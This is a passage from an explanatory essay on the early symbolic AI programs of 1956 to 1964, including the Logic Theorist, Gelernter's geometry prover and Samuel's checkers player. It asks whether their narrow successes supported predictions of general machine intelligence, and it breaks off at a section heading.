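# Early symbolic AI programs as evidence for general machine intelligence, and the first-step fallacy

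## Background: inferring general intelligence from a first working program

Between 1956 and 1964, researchers in the United States wrote five computer programs that did things most people believed required thought. The Logic Theorist proved theorems in logic, and the Geometry Theorem Machine proved theorems in school geometry. Arthur Samuel's program played checkers and improved with practice. STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English, and ANALOGY solved visual puzzles from intelligence tests in which the test-taker picks the figure that completes a pair. No program could do another's task, but some of the researchers who wrote them, and others in the young field, saw the programs as first steps toward general machine intelligence, the ability to handle the whole range of problems that people handle.

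The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this inference was a mistake. It became known as the first-step fallacy, which is to treat a limited early success as enough reason to expect that the whole goal will be reached. Bar-Hillel objected that the remaining steps might be much harder than the first, while Dreyfus questioned whether they led toward the goal at all. The dispute is still relevant because people still forecast the future of AI from what present systems can do.

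### Symbols and rules

All five programs belong to symbolic AI, which means they apply rules written by people to explicit symbols. A symbol here is a piece of data that stands for something. For example, in Evans's program ANALOGY, described in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (1964), the expression (INSIDE P2 P3) records that the shape labeled P2 in a drawing lies inside the shape labeled P3. The part of the program that looks for the answer compares and rearranges such expressions according to rules Evans wrote, without using the geometric meaning of INSIDE.

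Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, credit Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with a new way to think about the computer, which most people in the mid-1950s used for arithmetic. By 1955 the two men, working at the RAND Corporation, had concluded that a digital computer's strings of bits could stand for anything, including features of the real world. A programmer could then write rules for the relations between those features, and the machine could use the rules to infer further facts.

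The rival approach was to build networks of simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, and train them on data. By 1956 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had trained such a network, which he called a perceptron, to sort certain patterns into groups. Training changes the strengths of a perceptron's connections until its responses are correct, so nobody writes the sorting rule.

Samuel, writing in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959, drew much the same distinction between the two approaches. He expected the network approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that anyone could then build were far smaller than those of animals. He therefore chose the other approach, which required a programmer to start afresh for each new application but worked right away. Of the five programs, his checkers player is the least purely symbolic, since it adjusted numerical weights from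 experience. People still wrote in the rules of the game and the list of board features that the weights applied to.

### Search trees, heuristics and the combinatorial explosion

The theorem provers and the checkers player work by search. A search program starts from a situation, such as a position on a checkerboard, and lists every step the rules allow. It works out the situation each step would lead to, then does the same from each of those. The result can be drawn as a tree, with the starting situation as the root and each allowed step as a branch. A path is one sequence of steps leading away from the root. If the search goes deep enough, some path may end in a finished proof or a won game.

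The difficulty is the number of paths. With 10 choices at every step, there are 100,000 paths that are five steps long, and a machine that examines 1,000 paths a second needs 100 seconds to check them all. There are 10 billion paths that are ten steps long, and checking them takes the same machine 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. With *b* choices per step and a depth of *d* steps, there are *bᵈ* paths, so faster hardware helps little. With 10 choices per step, a machine a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

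Real games are far too large to search completely. Samuel estimated that following every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A machine that considered three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries.

How fast the tree grows depends heavily on the task. Checkers offers fewer choices per move than chess, because captures are compulsory and the pieces get in one another's way. If the same imaginary machine searches 20 steps deep with two choices per step, it has about a million paths to examine and finishes in under 18 minutes, but with ten choices per step it needs about three billion years. The choice of task therefore determines much of the search's difficulty before anyone writes the program.

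A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows a search but may exclude the answer. Heuristics were the Logic Theorist's selling point. The abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956), the RAND report on the program, contrasts the "systematic algorithms" of ordinary computing with heuristic methods like those observed in people. A heuristic that cuts the ten choices per step to three shortens the ten-step search from 116 days to about a minute.

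But the number of paths still explodes at greater depth. With three choices at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion paths, which would take 40 days to search. The heuristic may also discard the branch that contains the answer. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, takes an example from Newell's early thinking about chess. A program that never considers giving up its queen avoids a great deal of searching, but it will miss the sacrifice in the occasional game where it wins. Newell's first idea was to have the machine consider queen sacrifices once in a while, more or less at random. Dreyfus objected that a good player considers them when the position calls for it, and that nobody had found a heuristic for recognizing such positions.

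The problem persisted as the field grew. In a 1972 review quoted by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote that AI researchers admitted to being disappointed, and he named the failure to account for the combinatorial explosion as one general cause. Critics pointed out a similar problem outside symbolic AI, in the perceptron, which did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems got harder.

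### The five programs

The table gives the authors who feature most in the record. LISP is a programming language for handling lists of symbols.

| Program | Author | Date | Task | Computer or language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon | 1956 | Prove theorems in propositional logic | JOHNNIAC, at RAND |
| Geometry Theorem Machine | Herbert Gelernter | 1959 | Prove theorems in plane geometry | IBM 704 |
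| Checkers player | Arthur Samuel | 1959 | Play checkers and improve with experience | IBM 704 |
| STUDENT | Daniel Bobrow | 1964 | Solve algebra story problems stated in English | IBM 7094, in LISP |
| ANALOGY | Thomas Evans | 1964 | Answer geometric-analogy questions from intelligence tests | LISP |

Here, a demonstration is a working program shown performing a task that no machine had performed before. Applying this definition requires some care with the dates and the tasks.

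Newell and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to the National Academies' memoir *Allen Newell*, which describes the program as what is usually considered the birth of artificial intelligence. But *The Logic Theory Machine*, a report from July 1956, describes a specification of the system rather than a program running on a computer. Dreyfus dates the well-known result, proofs of 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, to 1957.

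The new part of Samuel's checkers program was its learning. Christopher Strachey had described a checkers program in 1952, and Samuel said that his own basic program was quite similar to it. Samuel reported that in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who had written the program. This was a more interesting achievement than playing legally, but saying "a computer learned checkers" might overstate it, because Samuel had supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features to weigh.

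### The inference in four parts

Set out step by step, the inference from a program like these to general intelligence runs as follows.

1. The program does task T.
2. In people, T needs intelligence.
3. Intelligence is a continuum: simple and general intelligence differ only in degree.
4. So more work of this kind will reach general intelligence.

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that early successes, together with the belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, had persuaded AI researchers that they could program any cognitive performance.

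**The program does T.** This is usually the safest of the four claims if T is described narrowly enough, but descriptions tend to widen in the retelling. In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow (1964) described T narrowly. He called the English that STUDENT accepted "comfortable but restricted", and he said that a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on the information in them. He chose algebra problems, he explained, because equations were a known and convenient way to store the information and methods for solving them already existed. Someone who hears only that a computer now understands English has a broader T in mind, and STUDENT is not evidence that a program can do it.

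Records of what each program did are relevant to this premise, and so are ablations, in which a researcher runs a program with one component removed to see what that component contributed. Ablations help to separate the success due to the program's method from the success due to its supplied structure, meaning the task, representation and rules that the designers chose.

**In people, T needs intelligence.** Few people would have disputed this for most of the five tasks. Evans pointed out that geometric analogies were widely thought to require considerable intelligence, and that colleges selected students using tests that contained them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, later wrote in *Vision and Description* that many people find it hard to imagine how a program could solve such a puzzle, because choosing the answer feels like grasping shapes intuitively.

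The premise leaves open whether a machine needs intelligence to do T. We can learn about a student from a test question because people who can answer it tend to have other abilities too, but a program can have that ability and none of the others. For example, multiplying long numbers mentally is a sign of talent in a person, but people infer little from a calculator's ability to multiply them. The most useful evidence comes from comparing rival methods. If a plain, exhaustive procedure does the task as well as a program built to imitate human reasoning, success at the task is weak evidence that the program reasons as people do.

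The inference depends mostly on the continuum assumption, the premise that intelligence is a continuum, which no single program could establish. Newell and Simon later put the idea boldly in their physical symbol system hypothesis, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote. According to the hypothesis, a system for manipulating symbols has everything that general intelligence requires, and any such system of sufficient size can be "organized further" to exhibit it. If that is right, the Logic Theorist was already the right kind of system and only had to be enlarged and organized.

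Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both object mainly to this part of the inference. Also, the existence of a continuum does little by itself to show that points further along it are within reach. A search five steps deep differs only in degree from one ten steps deep, but the imaginary machine finishes the first in less than two minutes and needs most of four months for the second.

The claim that more work of this kind will reach general intelligence is an extrapolation from what a program, or a series of programs, does now to what later ones will do. Simon made it openly in a 1957 talk that Dreyfus quotes, saying that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." Bobrow was more modest about STUDENT, which he called "a first step toward natural language communication with computers." But he, too, thought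 that a computer able to understand a natural language would be a big step toward an artificially intelligent machine.

Forecasts of this sort are useful as evidence because researchers can check them against what happened. The later record on the same tasks shows whether more work of the same kind carried the early programs further, or whether progress came when researchers changed the method. A forecaster cannot estimate a rate of progress from a first program alone, but measurements of successive AI systems on a common scale show how fast performance has risen on the measured tasks. They do not show whether those tasks lead toward general intelligence.

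## Programs that proved theorems: the Logic Theorist and the geometry machine

Anyone can check a proof line by line, so there is little doubt that the Logic Theorist and the Geometry Theorem Machine did their tasks. It is harder to say how much of the work their designers had already done for them. To judge that, we need to look at how each program found its proofs.

### How the Logic Theorist searched

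The Logic Theorist worked in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not," "or" and "implies." In *Principia Mathematica*, published from 1910 to 1913, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Early in the first volume, they proved several dozen theorems of propositional logic from five axioms, statements assumed without proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their program the axioms and had it search for proofs of the theorems.

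They also gave it Whitehead and Russell's definitions. The important one here defines "p implies q" as shorthand for "not-p or q." The program could replace either form with the other.

The program searched backward, from the theorem it had to prove toward statements it already had. It used three methods:

- **Substitution.** In an axiom or an earlier theorem, any statement may take the place of a letter, as long as it replaces that letter everywhere. If a substitution turns a known statement into the goal, the proof is finished.
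- **Detachment.** To prove B, the program looks for a known statement of the form "A implies B." It then tries to prove A, since A and "A implies B" together give B.
- **Chaining.** To prove "a implies c," the program looks for a known statement "a implies b" and tries to prove "b implies c." It can also start from the other end, with a known "b implies c," and try to prove "a implies b."

Only substitution can finish a proof; detachment and chaining replace one problem with another, which may be easier. The program therefore tried substitution on every new subproblem as soon as it created it. If that failed, it added the subproblem to a list. Once the program had tried all its methods on the original theorem, it took the next subproblem from the list and started again. It stopped when it found a proof, emptied the list, or ran out of time or memory.

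This is a search tree of the kind described earlier, in which each branch comes from a known statement. Each extra theorem in memory could shorten a proof, but it also gave the program one more thing to try at each step. To save time, the program first compared the goal with each known statement on simple features, such as the number of different letters, and skipped statements that looked too different. This similarity test was a heuristic, and it could skip the only statement that would have worked.

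### Two proofs from *Principia*

Theorem 2.01 reads "(p implies not-p) implies not-p." In other words, a statement that implies its own denial is false. The proof takes one substitution and one use of the definition:

1. Start from the axiom "(A or A) implies A."
2. Put not-p for A. This gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p."
3. By the definition of implication, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p." Exchanging them gives "(p implies not-p) implies not-p," which is the theorem.

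The program had to pick the right axiom and work out what to substitute for A. Once it had picked the axiom, the rest was mechanical. The axiom ends in A and the theorem ends in not-p, so A has to be not-p. Their beginnings then differ only in that one has "or" where the other has "implies," and the definition removes that difference.

Theorem 2.45, "not-(p or q) implies not-p," needs a subproblem. If it is false that at least one of two statements is true, then the first of them is false. Substitution alone does not give this, so the program worked backward by detachment:

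1. An earlier theorem reads "(A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A)." Its second half matches the goal if A is p and B is "p or q."
2. The first half then becomes the new problem: prove "p implies (p or q)."
3. Another earlier theorem reads "A implies (A or B)." Putting p for A and q for B solves the new problem, and with it the original one.

The program took about 12 minutes to find this proof, according to Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1957 paper *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine*. A reader can follow the proof in well under a minute but does not see the other subproblems that a search has to consider. On theorem 2.31, which moves the brackets in "p or (q or r)," the program worked for 23 minutes and then reported failure.

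### What the Logic Theorist proved

Shrager (2026) recounts in *Executable Archaeology* that Newell and Simon first simulated parts of the program by hand in 1956, with family members and students acting as its components. These simulations suggested that the program would prove the 60-odd theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. When it ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer in late 1956 and early 1957, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, or 73%. The program therefore did worse than the simulations had led its designers to expect, even on the task they had chosen for it.

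About half of the 38 proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) noted that the time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in the proof. These were short proofs, and the increase is what one would expect from the combinatorial explosion.

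Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory, so a faster computer with more storage might have found some of those proofs. But Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that one of the 14 theorems was beyond the program's methods, and they believed that another was too. To prove a theorem of that kind, the program would have needed a new method, not just more computing power.

Of the 38 successful proofs, 17 needed only substitution, so those theorems were little more than special cases of something already in memory. The other 21 required at least one subproblem. Across all runs, the program made 338 attempts to finish a subproblem by substitution, and 21 succeeded.

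The Logic Theorist benefited from the order of the theorems. It stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs, and Whitehead and Russell had arranged their chapter so that each theorem comes soon after the ones it depends on. Newell and colleagues reported that the program proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed to prove it from the axioms alone.

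Shrager ran a later version of the Logic Theorist, using code that Einar Stefferud published at RAND in 1963 as a teaching model. To run it, he built an interpreter for IPL-V, a programming language no longer used. The program proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it. The run took a few seconds on a laptop, and Shrager estimates that JOHNNIAC would have needed hours. The success rate of 70% is close to the original 73%, but the two are not comparable because the sets of theorems are different and Stefferud had added a new method for replacing parts of an expression.

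The program's failures are more informative than the number of theorems it proved. It proved "p implies not-not-p" but not "not-not-p implies p." It also failed to prove that p and not-not-p are equivalent, which requires both implications.

Another failure was theorem 2.21, "not-p implies (p implies q)." Its proof needs only the two kinds of step used for theorem 2.01. Substituting not-p for A and q for B in "A implies (A or B)" gives "not-p implies (not-p or q)," which the definition of implication turns into the theorem. The program had just proved the starting formula, written as "p implies (p or q)," so the proof did not require a long search. Either the program's rules for what to try led it away from the match, or the reconstruction still contains a fault. Shrager considers the results consistent with how the original behaved.

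### The shorter proof of theorem 2.85

The program's most famous result is a proof of theorem 2.85 shorter than the one in *Principia*. The theorem is that if "p or q" implies "p or r," then either p is true or q implies r. Whitehead and Russell proved it in six steps, using three earlier theorems, as the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt explained on a mailing list for logicians (Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*).

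The theorem is easy to see by considering two cases. If p is true, the conclusion holds immediately. If p is false, "p or q" is true exactly when q is, and "p or r" exactly when r is, so the premise and the conclusion both reduce to "q implies r." Because the theorem is so simple, Pratt found it quite plausible that a program could improve on the six steps while keeping to Whitehead and Russell's rules. He also asked whether anyone knew the argument the program had found.

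Simon showed the new proof to Russell, who was delighted. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper about it. According to some accounts Pratt collected, the journal would not publish a proof with a computer program as coauthor. According to another, it objected that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable.

Shrager, like many others, mentions this proof together with the 38 theorems, but theorem 2.85 cannot be one of them, because it is about the 66th in the chapter and the 38 came from the first 52. A program that only played back proofs from the book could not have produced a shorter one, so the result confirms that the search could find proofs that were not in the book. A single, easy case does not show how often the search could improve on a human proof.

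### What the designers of the Logic Theorist supplied

The Logic Theorist's search had a great deal to build on. Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied the notation, the methods, the order in which to try them and the similarity test. Whitehead and Russell supplied the axioms, the definitions and the helpful sequence of theorems. Every problem was a statement that somebody had already proved, so the program never had to decide whether a statement was true or worth proving. It only had to choose which known statement to use and find the substitution that made it fit.

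The runs showed that a computer could find short proofs that nobody had stored in it, which was still new, and that it could do so by working backward with heuristics. They did not show that it needed heuristics. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the letters, mechanically settles whether any formula in propositional logic always holds. The table for theorem 2.01 has two rows. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a rival program that proved the same theorems much faster by a fixed procedure.

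Pratt thinks this comparison misses the point of the Logic Theorist, because Newell and Simon wanted to model how people might solve such problems when they have to reason from given axioms. That is a fair account of their aim, but a list of proved theorems is then the wrong evidence. To support a claim about human thought, the researchers would have to compare the program's steps, including its mistakes, with those of people working on the same problems.

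### How the geometry machine used a diagram

Herbert Gelernter's group at IBM applied the same backward search to school geometry. Their program, which had about 20,000 instructions, proved its first theorem in the spring of 1959. Gelernter described it that year in *Realization of a Geometry Theorem Proving Machine*.

To prove that two segments were equal, the program could try to show that they were matching sides of two congruent triangles (triangles with the same shape and size) or opposite sides of a parallelogram. For each route, the statements it had to prove first became its subgoals. Proving two triangles congruent normally required three pairs of matching parts, so a single route could produce three subgoals, and the route failed if any one of them did.

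A figure with only a few points contains many triangles, and most pairs of them are not congruent. A program that used only the wording of the problem would spend most of its time trying to prove false statements. Gelernter addressed this by giving his program a diagram for each problem, which a person supplied as coordinates for the points. The program calculated lengths and angles from the coordinates and dropped any subgoal that was false in the diagram.

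This is a safe way to narrow a search. A statement that follows from the premises must be true in every figure that fits them, so one figure in which it is false is enough to rule it out. Apart from rounding errors, the test rejected only statements that did not follow from the premises. The chess rule about never giving up the queen, by contrast, can rule out a good move.

The test can rule out a subgoal but can't prove one, because two segments can happen to be equal in one particular drawing. The program therefore still had to prove every subgoal that passed. It did take some facts directly from the diagram, such as which side of a line a point lies on, as students do, usually without noticing.

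The program also used symmetry. For example, if AB equals AC in triangle ABC, and D and E are the midpoints of AB and AC, then swapping the names B and C, and also D and E, leaves the premises unchanged. Anything the program has proved about triangle ABE must then also hold for triangle ACD, without a second proof. When two subgoals were mirror images in this way, the program could work on one and ignore the other.

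### The isosceles triangle

The geometry machine's best-known proof shows that the angles opposite the two equal sides of an isosceles triangle are also equal. This theorem has long been nicknamed *pons asinorum*, the bridge of asses, apparently because it separated good students from bad ones.

Euclid proved it by extending the two equal sides and drawing further lines to make additional triangles. A simpler proof, which ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) also describes, draws a line that cuts the top angle in half and then shows that the two smaller triangles are congruent. Both proofs add something to the figure. The machine's proof adds nothing:

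1. The premise is that AB equals AC. The goal is to show that the angle at B equals the angle at C.
2. The angles will be equal if they are matching angles of congruent triangles. The figure contains only one triangle, but it can be read as ABC or as ACB. The new goal is to show that ABC and ACB are congruent.
3. Side AB of the first matches side AC of the second, and these are equal by the premise. Side AC of the first matches side AB of the second, and these are equal for the same reason.
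4. The angle at A is the same angle in both readings, and BC is the same side as CB. Either fact completes the match, so the triangles are congruent.
5. The angle at B in the first triangle matches the angle at C in the second. They are therefore equal.

A diagram helps at the second step. Matching the triangle with itself as ABC and BCA also pairs the angle at B with the angle at C, but this would require AB to equal BC. In a figure where AB and AC are 5 units long and BC is 6, those sides are not equal, so the program could drop this subgoal without trying to prove it.

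Many readers found the proof surprising. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 2016), a history of the proof, opens with a passage that recounts the computer's proof as part of a complaint that schools suppress children's creative instincts. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised the proof as a new discovery, but Pappus of Alexandria had noticed the same argument in the third century, as Pratt points out. Marvin Minsky had also found it in 1956, before Gelernter's program existed, by following a similar set of rules on paper.

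Minsky's version helps explain where the proof came from. People tend to see one triangle on the page, and it takes some imagination to compare it with itself. The program represented a triangle as a list of three letters. ABC and ACB were different lists, so it could compare them like any other two triangles. It also added extra lines only when it could not find a proof without them, and here it could. The proof is elegant, but it followed easily from the way the designers had chosen to represent triangles. Still, nobody had planned it, which shows that a program can produce results its designers did not foresee.

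### How far the geometry machine got

By 1960 the machine had solved more than fifty problems from high school textbooks and final examinations. Gelernter and his colleagues J. R. Hansen and D. W. Loveland reported on them in *Empirical Explorations of the Geometry Theorem Machine*. One easy problem was to prove that any point on the line that bisects an angle is equally far from the angle's two sides, which took the machine about 20 seconds.

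One of the hardest problems was about a trapezoid ABCD, a four-sided figure in which the sides BC and AD are parallel. E is the midpoint of the diagonal AC, and F is the midpoint of the diagonal BD. The line through E and F meets the side AB at M. The problem was to prove that M is the midpoint of AB.

The machine could not do this with the figure as given. After about eight minutes it printed a message that it was stuck, and it added a line to the figure. With that line, the proof goes like this:

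1. Draw a line from C through F, and extend it until it meets AD at a new point, K.
2. Triangles BCF and DKF are congruent, because F is the midpoint of BD and the parallel lines BC and AD make the angles match. So F is also the midpoint of CK.
3. In triangle ACK, the segment EF joins the midpoints of two sides. It is therefore parallel to the third side, AK, which lies along AD.
4. In triangle ABD, the line through F and M is parallel to AD and passes through the midpoint of BD. It must then pass through the midpoint of AB, so M is that midpoint.

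The full run took about 31 minutes. This result is more impressive than the isosceles triangle proof, though far fewer people have heard of it, because the program found an extra line that worked. Finding the right extra line is often the hardest part of a geometry problem.

Gelernter, Hansen and Loveland thought that an average high school student would find some of the problems quite difficult. They doubted that any but the brightest students could have solved the hardest ones given the same concepts and earlier theorems. That condition makes the comparison fairer in one way, since a student has usually seen many more worked examples. But it doesn't account for the machine's advantages. The machine received formal premises and exact coordinates, while a student has to read the problem in English and draw a suitable figure.

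The machine's range was also narrow. It proved statements about parallel lines, congruent triangles, and equal segments and angles in figures made of straight lines. When it was stuck, it could draw lines through existing points, which created new points only where lines crossed. It could not solve problems that called for a circle or a cleverly placed point elsewhere in the figure. The jump from 20 seconds to half an hour within a single school subject suggests that longer proofs would soon have become impractical.

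As with the Logic Theorist, people supplied the rules and the stock of theorems, and chose problems they knew had solutions. They also supplied the diagram, which was a large part of what kept the search small. The fifty proofs show that backward search can solve real examination problems when a person provides a good diagram. Without ablations, it is unclear how much each part of the program contributed.

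The diagram was probably the idea with the widest use beyond geometry. Reiter (1972), in *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, took Gelernter's machine as the prototype for a more general kind of theorem prover. Such a prover can check its subgoals against any model, meaning any specific example in which the premises are true, instead of a drawing. A suitable model is easy to find in geometry, where anyone can draw a triangle, but the prover still needs one for each new subject.

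## A program that learned to play: Samuel's checkers player

The Logic Theorist could reuse a theorem it had proved, but its way of searching never changed. Arthur Samuel's checkers player changed how it evaluated positions with experience, so it could improve without anyone rewriting it. It is famous for beating a well-known human player in 1962. Most of Samuel's evidence for learning came from other games, though people often treat that win as proof of how well the program learned.

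### How the program chose a move

The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and used the scores to pick a move. Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes the method in detail.

The score was a weighted sum. The program measured features of the position, such as the number of squares a side could move to, multiplied each one by a weight, and added up the results. A positive score favored the machine. The most important feature was the advantage in pieces, with a king counting one and a half times as much as an ordinary piece. (A piece becomes a king when it reaches the far side of the board, and can then move backward as well as forward.)

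Because the opponent also chooses moves, the program used a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the machine always picks the highest score available and the opponent always picks the lowest. Suppose the machine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +10 and −6, and the replies to B lead to +3 and +2. A could lead to the highest score, but the opponent would choose the reply that leads to −6. A is therefore worth −6 and B is worth +2, so the machine plays B. In a deeper search, the program worked back in this way from the last positions to the current one, and the result is called the backed-up score.

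The search normally went at least three moves deep, counting both sides' moves. It went deeper if a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading, but never beyond 20 moves.

By the time of Samuel's 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, the program also used alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. In the example, once the program has found that B is worth +2 and that one reply to A leads to −6, it can ignore the other reply to A. Samuel calculated that with eight choices per move and the moves examined in the ideal order, pruning would cut a ten-move search from over 1,000 hours to about five minutes. Unlike a heuristic, pruning never changes the result, and it let the program play better without learning anything about checkers.

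### Rote learning

Samuel's simpler learning method stored positions from past games with their backed-up scores. If a three-move search reached a stored position whose score had come from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead along that path. It could then store the new score and build on it in a later game.

Two kings almost always beat one, so once the program had stored those positions as wins, every move scored equally well and it could keep moving without finishing the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly for each move it was backed up. Quick wins then scored higher than slow ones, and slow losses higher than quick ones. He called this a sense of direction, and several of his early attempts at learning failed because they did not handle it properly.

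With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played very good openings and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve its middle game much. He rated this version as a better-than-average novice but "definitely not as an expert." Samuel chose its weights himself, rather than having the program learn them, by trying several sets and keeping the one that agreed best with the moves in published games.

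### Learning by adjusting the weights

In the second method, which Samuel called generalization learning, the program adjusted its own weights to make its immediate score for a position match the score from a deeper search. A deeper search takes more of the consequences into account, so its score can guide the adjustments when no human expert is available.

At each turn, the program compared the backed-up score of the current position with the score it had saved for the position at its previous turn. Samuel called the difference delta. A negative delta meant the earlier position had been worse than it looked, so the features that had made it look good should get less weight.

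For each feature, the program kept a number *C* between −1 and 1, which tracked how often that feature's contribution to the score had the same sign as delta. It updated the number as follows:

new *C* = old *C* + (*s* − old *C*) / *N*

Here *s* is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ. *N* grows with the number of times the program has used the feature, but it starts at 16 so that a new feature cannot swing wildly after one or two moves.

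Suppose the saved score was +20 and the backed-up score is +8, so delta is −12. Mobility contributed positively to the saved score, and control of the center contributed negatively. Both terms have a *C* of 0.20 and an *N* of 16.

- **Mobility** had the wrong sign, so its *C* falls to 0.20 + (−1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.125.
- **Center control** had the right sign, so its *C* rises to 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25.

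The program then turned these numbers into weights. The feature with the largest *C* got the maximum weight. For every other feature, the program divided the largest *C* by the feature's own *C*, rounded down to a whole number *n*, and set the weight to the maximum divided by 2ⁿ. Suppose the largest *C* is 0.48 and belongs to a feature that was zero in this position, so its *C* did not change. Before the update, mobility and center control each had a ratio of 0.48/0.20, or 2.4, and so a quarter of the maximum weight. Now the ratio is 3.84 for mobility and 1.92 for center control, so mobility drops to an eighth and center control rises to a half.

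One surprise could therefore halve one weight and double another, and in Samuel's first tests the weights jumped around. He had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to keep it from staying stuck. Over 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program partway through called it "tricky but beatable."

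Samuel found that an opponent's bad moves could distort the program's learning. A blunder by the opponent made delta positive, and the program gave credit to features that had not contributed to the gain. He made the program learn less from a positive delta, made other changes, and ran a second series. In the first 28 games of that series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

These games are good evidence of learning, because Alpha and Beta had the same rules, search and list of features but different weights. But they show only that the program improved on its earlier versions. After one series of 28 games, it still could not win a standard ending, two kings against one with the lone king in the double corner. Samuel's claim that the program could learn to outplay its author also depends on how well the author played, and in the 1967 paper Samuel described the programmer as "not a very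 good checker player."

### What Samuel supplied

The program learned how much weight to give each feature, and in which direction. Samuel supplied nearly everything else:

- the rules of checkers and a compact way to represent the board
- the look-ahead procedure and the conditions for ending a search
- the sense of direction
- the assumption that having more pieces than the opponent is good
- a list of 38 other features, of which the program used 16 at a time

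The assumption about pieces defined the task. Samuel wrote that reversing the assumption's sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the object is to lose pieces, and that learning would only make it better at that game.

The list of features contained much of the program's knowledge of checkers. One feature gave credit for guarding the back row, another for threatening two pieces at once. Samuel had first tried to score positions with abstract measures of how the pieces were spread over the board, ignoring the usual ideas of checkers players, but none worked. The program could replace a feature that seemed useless with another from the list, but it could not invent one. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features, but said that nobody had found a satisfactory way to make this happen.

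In the 1959 experiments, Samuel refused to give the program standard openings or other advice on how to play. He later relaxed this policy and had the program learn from about 250,000 positions in games played by masters, adjusting its scoring to favor the moves the masters had chosen. The program learned much faster this way than from its own games, but experts now supplied the examples as well as some of the ideas behind the features.

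### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1961, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were compiling *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of AI research, and asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel arranged for the program to play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, and it won their 1962 game.

*IBM's Research News* called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Both descriptions overstated his record, according to a 1997 account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on the later champion program Chinook. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the account. Nealey had not yet won the state title, which he took in 1966, and no recognized master had ever won that event. He had not played in the major tournaments and seems to have made his name by beating local players.

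Schaeffer was equally critical of the game itself. According to Chinook's analysis, the position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the machine get a king unopposed. Schaeffer thought this move alone showed that Nealey was not among the nation's foremost players. The machine later made a serious mistake that weakened its back row and gave Nealey a chance to draw. Samuel's notes describe that move as a master stroke that made the win certain. Nealey missed the chance, and afterward wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep."

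Nealey also pointed out that nearly all the moves before his mistake had already appeared in print. The program still had to turn its advantage into a win, which a weak program might not have managed. But the game mostly shows what it could do after its opponent's mistake.

### Results against stronger players

Nealey got a rematch the following year, playing six games by mail over more than five months. He won one and drew five. Including the 1962 game, he and the program had each won once and drawn five times, which suggests that the program was about as strong as he was. That was a considerable achievement for the time, though far short of mastering the game.

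The program did worse against the best players. Samuel reported that in a 1965 match the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games played by mail but drew one hurried game played face to face. The Pacific Coast champion, K. D. Hanson, also beat the program twice. Schaeffer writes that in 1966 it played four games each against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight "rather easily." The two accounts differ on dates and details, but the program doesn't win a game in either.

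A single win is weak evidence of playing strength, especially when someone is looking for the best game to publish. A program with only a one-in-five chance of winning each game against players like Nealey would still have a 67% chance of winning at least one game in five. The Nealey game shows that the program could beat a competent player who made a mistake, but not how often it could do so.

The game is even weaker evidence about learning. The machine might have won because of its learned weights, the depth of its search or the features Samuel had chosen. To tell these apart, the program would have had to play the same opponent without its learned weights. Even if learning did make the difference, the result would apply only to a task with fixed rules, a clear goal and a useful list of features. Samuel had picked a game partly because it had definite rules, and he noted that many economically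 important problems lack them.

### How one win came to mean that checkers was solved

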